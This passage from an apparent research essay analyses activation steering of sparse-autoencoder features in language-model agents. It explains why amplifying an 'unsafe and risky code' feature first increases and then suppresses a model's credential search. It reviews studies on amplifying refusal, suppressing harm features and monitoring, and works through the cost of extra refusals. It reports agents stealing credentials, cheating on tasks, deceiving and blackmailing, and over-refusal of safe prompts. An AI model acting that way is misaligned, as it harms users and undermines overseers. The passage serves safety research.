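*M* is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after contexts without it. A token with a probability of 8% after contexts with the concept and 2% after contexts without it has an *M* of ln 4, or about 1.4.

According to the theorem, tokens with the highest *M* become steadily more likely as strength increases, and those with the lowest become steadily less likely. The probability of every other token rises to exactly one peak and then falls. The peak can be at a positive or negative strength, and tokens of the target concept peak at higher strengths than other tokens do.

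A token's probability can rise and then fall because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one. As steering gets stronger, probability shifts towards tokens with a high *M*, so the probability-weighted average of *M* rises. A token's probability increases while its own *M* is above that average and decreases once the average exceeds it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the pattern on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including "evil", "joy" and "lying", and plotted the probabilities of the tokens that were most likely under very strong steering. As steering strength increased, most of these probabilities rose to a peak and then fell, while a few kept rising. The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. When the researchers steered at middle layers,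 the dominant tokens generally did not have the most extreme values of *M*, although they did at the final layer.

By another theorem in the same paper, the target concept as a whole keeps becoming more likely as steering gets stronger, even though most of its individual tokens peak and decline. The theory would therefore predict no fall in misbehaviour if the "unsafe and risky code" feature simply steered Mythos Preview towards it. For misbehaviour to fall, the steering must favour some other outcome more, and in the credential search the obvious candidate is refusal.

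A rise and fall can also come from the measurement. In the experiments on whole concepts, steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" seemed to make the concept more common, then less common, then more common again. The early rise came largely from a judge model that counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it. Anthropic also used a language model to judge the credential search, so it would be worth checking by hand that the extra misbehaviour under moderate steering in the unplotted settings was real.

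### Three outcomes instead of a vocabulary

The same arithmetic can be applied to what an agent does next. The example below uses invented numbers and is an illustration, not a fit to Mythos Preview. It treats a whole continuation as a single choice among ordinary work, misbehaviour and refusal, with these logits at steering strength *s*:

$$\ell_{\text{ordinary}} = 2, \qquad \ell_{\text{misbehaviour}} = 1 + 2s, \qquad \ell_{\text{refusal}} = -3 + 5s$$

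The units of *s* are arbitrary. At *s* = 1 the logits are 2, 3 and 2, so the probability of misbehaviour is *e*³ divided by (*e*² + *e*³ + *e*²), or 57.6%.

| Steering strength | Ordinary work | Misbehaviour | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 11.9% | 87.6% |

To see why misbehaviour turns around, write its probability as *p*ₘ = *e*^ℓₘ / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of the three exponentials. Taking logarithms gives ln *p*ₘ = ℓₘ − ln *Z*. Differentiating with respect to *s* and multiplying by *p*ₘ gives

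$$\frac{dp_m}{ds} = p_m\Bigl(\ell_m' - \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i'\Bigr)$$

The slope of the misbehaviour curve is the probability of misbehaviour multiplied by the difference between misbehaviour's logit slope and the probability-weighted average logit slope. The logit slopes here are 0 for ordinary work, 2 for misbehaviour and 5 for refusal. Without steering, ordinary work dominates and the average is only 0.56, so misbehaviour rises as steering increases. It peaks at 58.1% when *s* is about 0.92, where the average reaches 2. At *s* = 1, refusal is common enough to bring the average to 2.21, and misbehaviour has started to fall.

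Refusal's logit rises by 5 for every unit of steering, with no threshold. Refusal only appears to switch on late because it starts out so unlikely. An early rise in the logit takes refusal from under 0.1% to 0.5%, which is almost invisible on a plot, while an equal rise later takes it from 21% to 88%. A refusal curve that stays flat and then shoots up is therefore not enough to show that the model has a circuit with a threshold.

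Now suppose that the slopes stay the same, but misbehaviour and refusal are both more likely without steering:

$$\ell_{\text{ordinary}} = 2, \qquad \ell_{\text{misbehaviour}} = 4 + 2s, \qquad \ell_{\text{refusal}} = 2 + 5s$$

| Steering strength | Ordinary work | Misbehaviour | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% |

Misbehaviour now falls with steering in either direction, as the credential search did. As in Anthropic's description, ordinary work replaces misbehaviour under negative steering, and refusal replaces it under positive steering. The peak is at *s* = −0.08, but misbehaviour there is only 0.3 percentage points more common than without steering, a difference that an experiment would be very unlikely to detect.

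One mechanism can therefore produce both shapes that Anthropic reported, depending on the baseline. With these slopes, weak positive steering increases misbehaviour if unsteered refusals are less than two-thirds as common as ordinary work, and reduces it if they are more common than that. The exact ratio depends on the invented slopes, but the mechanism makes a testable prediction that settings where misbehaviour rises first should have fewer refusals, relative to ordinary work, before any steering. As suggested earlier, a high starting rate of misbehaviour could hide a rise, but under this mechanism there may be no rise at all.

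Results from other models support the view that the starting situation can shift a curve. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six open models in ordinary chat and in agent tasks. In agent tasks, Gemma 3 12B reached half its maximum response at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 21% more strength than in chat, though that increase was uncertain under a stricter rule about which strengths to include. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score, steering seemed more effective in agent tasks at one strength and less effective at another. Comparing two settings at only one strength can therefore make them look as though they work differently.

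The three-outcome account still requires refusal to respond more steeply than misbehaviour. If refusal's slope in the first example were 1 instead of 5, misbehaviour would keep rising, reaching 95% at *s* = 2. So the account includes the part of Anthropic's explanation that links the feature to refusal in some way, but it does not assume that the feature works differently at low and high strength.

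Refusal could respond more steeply because the feature's direction may come from text full of security warnings, so that adding it promotes warnings more than risky commands. The number of steps in an agent's task could also steepen the response. Suppose steering raises the chance of refusing at each step from 1% to 10%. Over ten independent steps, the chance of refusing at least once rises from about 10% to 65%. The odds of refusal go up 11-fold at each step but about 18-fold over the whole task.

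Measured relative to ordinary work, the example has four adjustable numbers, enough to fit many curves after the fact. It also assumes that logits change linearly with steering strength, which is at best approximately true of real models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived their theorem for average differences between contexts and left SAE features to future work. The example does predict that misbehaviour can have only one peak, so a reliable curve with two peaks would count against it.

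### Damage from strong steering

Misbehaviour could also fall because strong steering disrupts the model. Real models rescale the residual stream before computing logits, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this makes the effect of steering level off. At extreme strengths, the logits no longer depend on the prompt, only on the steering vector. A model in this state couldn't search for credentials because it couldn't respond to what it found.

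Damage begins well before that point. In the simplified model, small amounts of steering in either direction increase prediction error in proportion to the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the added error. Tests on a million tokens of web text showed the same U-shaped curve near zero in all the models. But the intended effect of steering often grows roughly in proportion to the strength at first. Suppose steering adds 30*s* percentage points to the rate of some behaviour and damage removes 20*s*². The behaviour would peak at *s* = 0.75 and return to its starting rate at 1.5, even with no refusals. This is only suggestive, because a model that gets worse at predicting web text hasn't necessarily lost the ability to misbehave.

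In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, pirates and famous scientists, at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the target typically rose to a peak at low or moderate strengths and then declined, although a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout. Llama has no obvious reason to refuse to talk like a pirate, so a refusal circuit isn't needed to explain why pirate talk declined. But misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier than personas such as pirates, and damage to the model's output doesn't fully explain that difference.

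In agents, the shape of the curve depends on the steering direction. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied a version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. To build vectors for five traits, Yap trained probes to predict each trait from SAE activations and converted the probes' weights into directions in the residual stream. The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help.

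The results fell into three types:

- **Inverted U:** for autonomy and deference, the model took more actions of its own as steering increased, until its behaviour collapsed.
- **Phase transition:** for eagerness to use tools, moderate steering left more tasks without any tool call, while stronger steering produced a burst of web searches.
- **Pure suppression:** for persistence and risk calibration (willingness to take risks), the model asked the user for help less often but did not do more on its own instead.

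The table gives the figures for two of these vectors. "Own actions" are tool calls other than asking the user for help.

| Strength | Autonomy: own actions per task | Autonomy: tasks with no tool call | Tool use: own actions per task | Tool use: tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
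| 5 | 0 | 100% | not given | not given |

The curve's shape can depend on what the experimenter measures. With the tool-use vector, the average number of own actions rises with each increase in steering strength, while the share of tasks with no tool call rises and then falls. Yap's main plot shows an effect size, which is the change in the average divided by the spread between tasks. It rises from 0.32 to 0.63 and then falls to 0.39, because the strongest steering raised the average but also made the number of actions vary much more between tasks.

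Yap treats making no tool calls as a sign of incoherence, but a model that declined a task would look the same as one that produced gibberish. Even the unsteered model made no tool calls in 38% of tasks. We therefore can't tell from the pure-suppression curves whether the model was damaged or had become reluctant to act.

The damage also depends on more than the size of the added vector. Relative to the typical size of the residual stream, the strongest tool-use vector was larger than the strongest deference vector (12.8 against 10.2). Yet the model still made tool calls in 74% of tasks with the tool-use vector and in none with the deference vector. The vectors acted at different layers, which may explain some of this difference.

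*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that even random directions can change how often a model refuses, so steering experiments need random directions of matched length as controls. Anthropic doesn't mention such a control for the credential search, although it used a control elsewhere in the same system card. When it steered Mythos Preview away from awareness of being tested, it also steered with contrasts between harmless sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, which had modest or no significant effects on misaligned behaviour. This result is somewhat reassuring about small pushes in general, but Anthropic subtracted those vectors at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, and measured different behaviour.

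Anthropic observed that suppression often began well before the model became incoherent. This is good evidence against the idea that the model had stopped making sense, but it's less conclusive about subtler damage. A credential search takes many connected steps, and a model might lose track of them while still writing fluent sentences.

The refusals are stronger evidence against damage as the main explanation, because a damaged model would be expected to drift off task, repeat itself or give up, not to point out a danger. Damage also doesn't explain why misbehaviour rises under moderate steering in the unplotted settings. It may contribute to the fall at high strengths, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation for the credential search. It is harder to tell whether the refusals needed a threshold.

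Pinto gives an example of a fall caused by damage. In one test of OLMo 2 7B as an agent, the measured response reached 99.5% at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43. But only 23% of the outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. A curve fitted to these points put the halfway strength at 37, a strength Pinto had not tested. Pinto excluded the result, even though it was the largest shift of its kind in the study. Plotting coherence at each strength, alongside misbehaviour and refusal, would show whether any of the unplotted curves in Mythos Preview have this problem.

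### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table sets out what each explanation predicts, assuming in each case that it is the whole story.

| Test | Refusal pathway with a threshold | Steeper refusal response, no threshold | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the log-odds of refusal against ordinary work | Flat, then rising | Roughly a straight line | No consistent rise |
| Measure refusal representations before any refusal text | Jump at a certain strength | Grow gradually | Little change |
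| Hold refusal representations at their unsteered values | Fall disappears | Fall disappears | Fall remains |
| Steer the pretrained model | Rise with little or no fall | Little or no fall, if post-training made refusal respond steeply | Similar fall |
| Steer with an emotionally neutral feature for similar content | Mostly promotes the action | Mostly promotes the action | Similar fall at similar strengths |

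The log-odds plot is the most direct test for a threshold. In both three-outcome examples, the log of the ratio of refusal's probability to ordinary work's probability rises by exactly 5 for each unit of steering. With a threshold, it would stay nearly flat at low strengths. Rare refusals are hard to measure, however. If the true rate is 0.5%, 400 continuations will contain only two refusals on average, so the experiment would need many thousands of continuations at low strengths or a way to estimate the probability of refusal directly.

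The second test would measure activity in refusal features or along a refusal direction at the last token before the model replies. Activity that appears only after the model has written "I can't" could be a response to its own words. Yap's results suggest that the earlier tokens matter. The autonomy vector had no significant effect when added only during generation, but a large one when also added while the model read the prompt. That may partly reflect this model's unusual architecture, in which most layers carry information forward through a running memory. Researchers would also need to subtract whatever the steering vector itself adds along the refusal direction, because any overlap between the two would otherwise look like a response from the model.

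Early activity would still not prove that the refusal representation causes the refusal, because a direction that predicts a behaviour may not control it. Yap's probes for risk calibration and tool use, which came from the same SAE at the same layer, predicted their traits almost equally well. But steering with the tool-use vector made the model act more, while steering with the risk vector only suppressed its requests for help.

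Holding refusal representations at their unsteered values is therefore the key test of whether refusal causes the fall. In the first three-outcome example, fixing refusal's logit at −3 would let misbehaviour climb to 73% at *s* = 1 and 95% at *s* = 2, instead of dropping to 12%. If misbehaviour in Mythos Preview still fell and the output became confused, damage would be the better explanation. A partial fall would be harder to interpret, because refusal seems to involve many features and the researchers might have missed some. The test also can't show whether refusal has a threshold, because the fall should disappear either way.

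Anthropic has already built most of what the test requires for the pretrained model. It had the pretrained and final models continue transcripts cut just before a misaligned action. Many of the behaviours were already present in the pretrained model. Task cheating and overeagerness became more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became modestly less common. Steering both models on these transcripts would show whether the fall in misbehaviour under strong steering depends on post-training. If the pretrained model also refused under strong steering, it might have learned to link risky code with refusal from text in which people warn against such code.

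Post-training often changed the effects of individual features, so if misbehaviour did not fall under strong amplification in the pretrained model, a missing refusal pathway might not be the reason. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would need to confirm that the feature still fires on unsafe code in that model, and that adding it still activates representations of risky actions.

The neutral feature would ideally represent the same actions without the sense of danger. A feature for debugging tools or for reading a program's memory might work, if it was also active during the credential search and was not especially similar to unpleasant emotions. Researchers should add it at the same strengths as "unsafe and risky code", starting from a transcript cut early enough that the search could still become more common. If the neutral feature increased the search and the unsafe one led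 to refusals, that would support the idea that the negative connotation matters. If both led to refusals, the content alone might be enough, perhaps because later layers represent reading another program's memory as dangerous. Adding random directions of the same length would then show whether the refusals depended on the content.

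## Using such features to make a model safer: what amplifying, suppressing and monitoring achieve

To use a safety-related feature, a developer needs to know how much misbehaviour an intervention prevents and how it affects the rest of the model's work, but not whether refusal has a threshold. Most of the evidence comes from chat models, in which researchers have amplified features that produce refusals, suppressed features linked to harm, or done both at once.

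### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues made the fullest early attempt to make a model safer by amplifying its features. They took the 52 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens when Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped each feature to 12 while the model answered 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, including disguised ones.

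Only 13 of the 52 features raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, four of them by less than a percentage point. Features 22373 and 20528 raised it the most, from 58% to 97% and 84% respectively. The researchers chose 22373 for their main experiments because it had the strongest effect, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 65%, compared with 18% for 20528. Without steering, the model refused unsafe prompts 52 points more often than safe ones. That gap shrank to 32 points with 22373 and grew to 66 with 20528, so the model distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones better when steered with the weaker feature.

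The table shows the main results for feature 22373 on the full Wild Guard test and two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). For the last column, the researchers steered the model only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Clamped to 12 on "unsafe" prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
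| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| MMLU score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K score | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it got more questions wrong. The researchers found no refusals in its answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Amplifying a feature for philosophy lowered scores by a similar or greater amount, which suggests that the losses come from strong steering in general rather than from steering for safety in particular.

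Steering only on suspicious prompts avoided most of the damage. However, the same team built Wild Guard and the classifier, so the classifier may work less well on prompts from other sources.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's existing value instead of clamping it, hoping to strengthen it only where it was already relevant, but this worked worse. They tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Multiplying by 100 left refusals of unsafe prompts at 90.5% but raised refusals of safe ones from 21.6% to 32.8%. Multiplying by 500 raised refusals of safe prompts to 74% and cut the MMLU score to 1.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. The feature was evidently somewhat active on harmless questions too, and multiplication amplified it there.

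The clamping value needed also varied with the type of attack. One type adds a string of characters to a request, optimised to make the model comply. Clamping both of the best features to 4 cut its success rate from 54% to 13%, with almost no loss on the benchmarks. In another type, a second language model rewrote the request until it worked. Clamping feature 22373 to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks only from 91% to 87%, while clamping it to 12 cut the rate to 10%. The first result may be optimistic, because the attackers had optimised their strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the steering could optimise against the steered model instead.

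### Adding refusal with fewer side effects

Two studies from 2026 show how much the method matters. Luo and colleagues compared two ways of making Gemma 2 9B refuse harmful requests: amplifying a group of SAE features aligned with refusal, and adding a single refusal direction. Without steering, the model complied with 90.8% of the harmful requests and scored 70% on GSM8K.

| Average change to the residual stream | Harmful compliance, SAE features | GSM8K, SAE features | Harmful compliance, single direction | GSM8K, single direction |
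|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% of its length | 17.3% | 51.3% | 36.3% | 67.1% |
| 36% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 22.7% | 67.7% |
| 47% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 14.2% | 67.7% |

At each steering strength, the SAE features prevented more harm than the single direction but did much more damage to the model's maths. In a fairer comparison, with both methods reducing harmful compliance to 30%, the single direction lowered the GSM8K score by 3 points and the SAE features lowered it by 19. The output stayed coherent throughout, so a check for garbled text would have missed the damage. The comparison may not hold for every way of adding the direction, since Luo and colleagues found in other experiments that the ranking of methods could reverse depending on whether they steered at one layer or all of them.

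Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, combined suppression and amplification. They worked mainly with Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model that has not been through chat training, and wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as a crowdfunding question that is really about money laundering. Their method has three steps:

1. Let the unsteered model write the start of its answer, up to 32 tokens, and find the 12 features that contribute most to it.
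2. Discard that text, set those features to zero and start the answer again.
3. During the first eight tokens of the new answer, amplify two features that are active when the model writes refusals.

An optional gate measures how closely the features active on a prompt match those typical of harmful prompts, and turns the method on only when the match exceeds a threshold. For comparison, the researchers also clamped 40 harm-linked features to −1 without amplifying refusal.

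| Intervention | Harmful answer | Refusal | Other safe answer | Collapsed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Harm-linked features clamped to −1 | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| REINS with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

Without the gate, REINS raised refusals on matched harmless prompts from 3.7% to 22.3% and more than halved the model's score on a test of open-ended conversation. With the gate, the refusal rate was 4.7% and the conversation score was almost back to its original level. In Gemma 3 1B, a small chat-trained model, REINS was less effective, reducing harmful answers from 82% to 52%.

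Both this gate and the classifier used with Phi-3 Mini depend on the prompt looking harmful. The user's request in the credential search was harmless, so a gate that checked only the request would probably have stayed shut. To be useful for agents, a gate would have to keep checking the model's own commands.

### Amplifying a feature for unsafe content

O'Brien and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, amplified features chosen for their link to refusal. Amplifying a dual-role feature such as "unsafe and risky code" to make a model safer is riskier, because too little amplification may make the misbehaviour more common.

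A developer would need an amplification strength that is high enough to inhibit misbehaviour in every setting and low enough not to damage the model in any. Such a strength may not exist. Suppose amplification makes a model more likely to delete files at strengths up to 0.12, while strengths of 0.1 or more spoil its answers to maths questions. Any strength that made file deletions rarer would then also spoil the maths answers.

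Amplifying refusal directly is a more sensible way to produce refusals. It does so without first amplifying unsafe content, although it can still cause unnecessary refusals and damage. Amplifying the unsafe-content feature would be worthwhile if it helped the model recognise particular dangers and so refuse harmless work less often. Researchers could test this by comparing the two interventions at strengths that prevent the same amount of misbehaviour.

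### Suppressing it

Suppression is attractive for agents because it might let the model carry on with legitimate work, as Mythos Preview did in the credential search under strong negative steering. Ding and colleagues found something similar when they used only the suppressing half of REINS. Harmful answers became less common, and many of the answers that replaced them were safe but did not explicitly refuse.

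Suppressing such a feature might also remove the model's ability to recognise a risk. This is still a hypothesis for agents, but there is some evidence for it in chat models. Yeo and colleagues found that suppressing harm features weakened refusal features in the models they studied.

A result from Ding and colleagues also fits, but the evidence is mixed. On AdvBench, a set of undisguised harmful requests, clamping harm-linked features to −1 raised the rate of harmful answers from 49.1% to 66.5%, while setting random features to zero barely changed it. But the same kind of clamping reduced harmful answers on the disguised requests and slightly reduced them on a third set. On a fourth set, changing random features raised harmful answers even more than clamping the harm-linked ones did. The model was also a base model, so it had less trained caution to lose.

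The credential search could not reveal this danger because Anthropic started from a transcript in which the model had already misbehaved, so there was little good judgement for suppression to remove. A better test would start from transcripts in which the model notices a risk and declines to take it. If subtracting the feature made the model go ahead, the hypothesis would hold for that case.

Some legitimate tasks may also depend on the feature. A model reviewing code for security flaws presumably needs to represent unsafe code to point it out. Suppressing the feature throughout a company's coding tool might make the model write fewer dangerous commands but approve more of those written by other people.

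### Monitoring it

Monitoring doesn't change the model's activations, so it can't cause refusals or damage by itself. But an active feature shows only that something in the text is relevant to a risk, not what the model has decided to do. In the permissions-flag session, an alarm on the "policy violation" feature would have gone off both when Mythos Preview tried to include the flag and when it accepted the block.

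False alarms are a problem even for an accurate monitor when misbehaviour is rare. The gate in Ding and colleagues' study opened on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. If a monitor did equally well on 1,000 agent sessions, 10 of which went wrong, it would flag all 10 and about 35 of the others, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. That could be acceptable if each alarm led to a quick human check, but much less so if it ended the session.

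A feature that helps predict a behaviour does not necessarily control it either. The philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini was one of the 52 active during the Molotov cocktail refusal, but when O'Brien and colleagues amplified it, refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 58% to 34%. When asked how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, the model discussed sabotage as "a critique of reason". Yap's probe for an agent's willingness to take risks had the same limitation.

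A monitor can still work in these cases, because it needs only a reliable association between the feature and the behaviour. But subtracting a feature that predicts cheating may not stop the cheating. The feature could be a consequence of the decision to cheat, or track some circumstance that often accompanies it.

### Choosing a feature and a dose in advance

Testing every candidate by steering takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know beforehand which features are likely to have side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of Wikipedia passages, then measured how consistently the feature changed next-token scores across passages and how many features in a later layer it disturbed, relative to the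 size of its effect on those scores.

The predictions used only information available without steering, such as how closely a feature's decoder direction aligned with those of other features. They were better than predictions based on how often or how strongly the feature was naturally active. Duan then used the predictions to choose features likely to have few side effects, and compared these with features likely to have many.

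| Model | More consistent effect | Fewer other features disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes, though not under the strictest statistical correction |
| Pythia-70M | Yes | No clear difference |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Yes, slightly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No clear difference | Yes, by about a quarter |

The most useful predictor also differed between models. Such screening could shorten a list of candidates, but it does not show whether a feature promotes or inhibits misbehaviour. A feature that disturbs very little else could still, when weakly amplified, make an agent more likely to steal credentials.

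A developer also has to measure the right amplification strength again for each snapshot of the model, because post-training often changes what individual features do, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Suppose that a feature promotes misbehaviour most at a strength of 0.05 in an early snapshot and inhibits it at 0.1. If further training moved the peak to 0.1, the strength that used to inhibit misbehaviour would now promote it most.

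Retraining the SAE could cause similar problems even if the model stayed the same. When Duan replaced the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with ones four times as large, side effects were still predictable, but the screening no longer helped find features that disturbed fewer others. It now helped find features with more consistent effects.

### A checking procedure

The results so far suggest the following checks before anyone uses a feature to make an agent safer:

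1. Collect transcripts from several tasks in which the model misbehaved, and cut each one just before the decisive step. Add transcripts in which the model noticed a risk and declined to take it, and ordinary tasks that involve no risk.
2. Steer with the feature at a range of negative and positive strengths, with several close to zero, where a rise is easiest to miss. Separately, set the feature's activation to zero.
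3. Sort the continuations into misbehaviour, refusal, ordinary completion and incoherence, and plot all four rates. Count any other harmful action as misbehaviour, even if it isn't the one under study.
4. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length.
5. Measure the model's abilities on several kinds of task at each strength under consideration.
6. Have a second judge score the same continuations, and read a sample by hand.
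7. Repeat the whole procedure for each new snapshot of the model or new SAE.

The third step guards against false successes. One method that Ding and colleagues tested reduced harmful answers on AdvBench to 0%, but only because every output had collapsed. The instruction to count other harms is included because, in the anger experiment, a different harm replaced the blackmail.

Random controls and varied ability tests matter because an intervention can damage some abilities and barely affect others. When Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 random SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, its MMLU score fell only from 69% to 68%, and it refused harmless requests hardly more often. But its GSM8K score dropped from 70% to 38%, which a developer who checked only MMLU and refusals would have missed.

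Judges can also be badly wrong. Luo and colleagues evaluated the much smaller Gemma 2 2B with two judges, one that checked for unsafe text and another that checked whether the model had carried out the harmful request. After one intervention, the first judge classified 47.7% of outputs as successful jailbreaks, and the second only 0.8%.

The experiment needs a large sample of ordinary tasks, because a small rise in refusals matters but is hard to detect. An experimenter would need about 430 tasks with steering and another 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 10%.

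### What extra refusals cost

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 sessions would go wrong without steering. If amplifying a feature prevents all 10 but raises the refusal rate in the other 990 by 5 percentage points, the model refuses in about 50 more good sessions, or 5 for each bad session prevented. If amplification prevents only half of the bad sessions, with the same increase in refusals, the ratio doubles to 10 for each one prevented.

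In general, the number of good sessions lost for each bad one prevented is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\delta}{p\,q}$$

Here *p* is the share of sessions that would go wrong, *q* is the share of those that steering prevents, and δ is the increase in refusals among the rest. The ratio depends heavily on *p*. If only one session in 1,000 would go wrong, the same 5-point increase adds at least 50 refusals in good sessions for each bad session prevented.

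Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad sessions would do. A user whose bug fix is refused can usually try again or do the work by hand. Losing five or even fifty sessions may therefore be justified if it prevents the deletion of a customer database, but probably not if it only prevents an untidy workaround that a reviewer would catch.

The loss from a real intervention can be much larger or smaller than 5 points. Clamping the refusal feature to 10 raised Phi-3 Mini's refusal rate on safe Wild Guard prompts by 34.6 percentage points, which would mean losing about 340 of the 990 good sessions. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because some of those prompts imitate jailbreaks. REINS, with its gate, raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by only one point and prevented about 70% of harmful answers. At these rates, it would lose about 10 good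 sessions and prevent 7 bad ones, if the gate could detect an agent's misbehaviour as reliably as it detected harmful prompts.

These calculations assume that steering reduces misbehaviour, but weakly amplifying a dual-role feature may not. If it raised the number of bad sessions from 10 to 14 and the refusal rate by one percentage point, the developer would lose about 10 good sessions and get 4 more bad ones.
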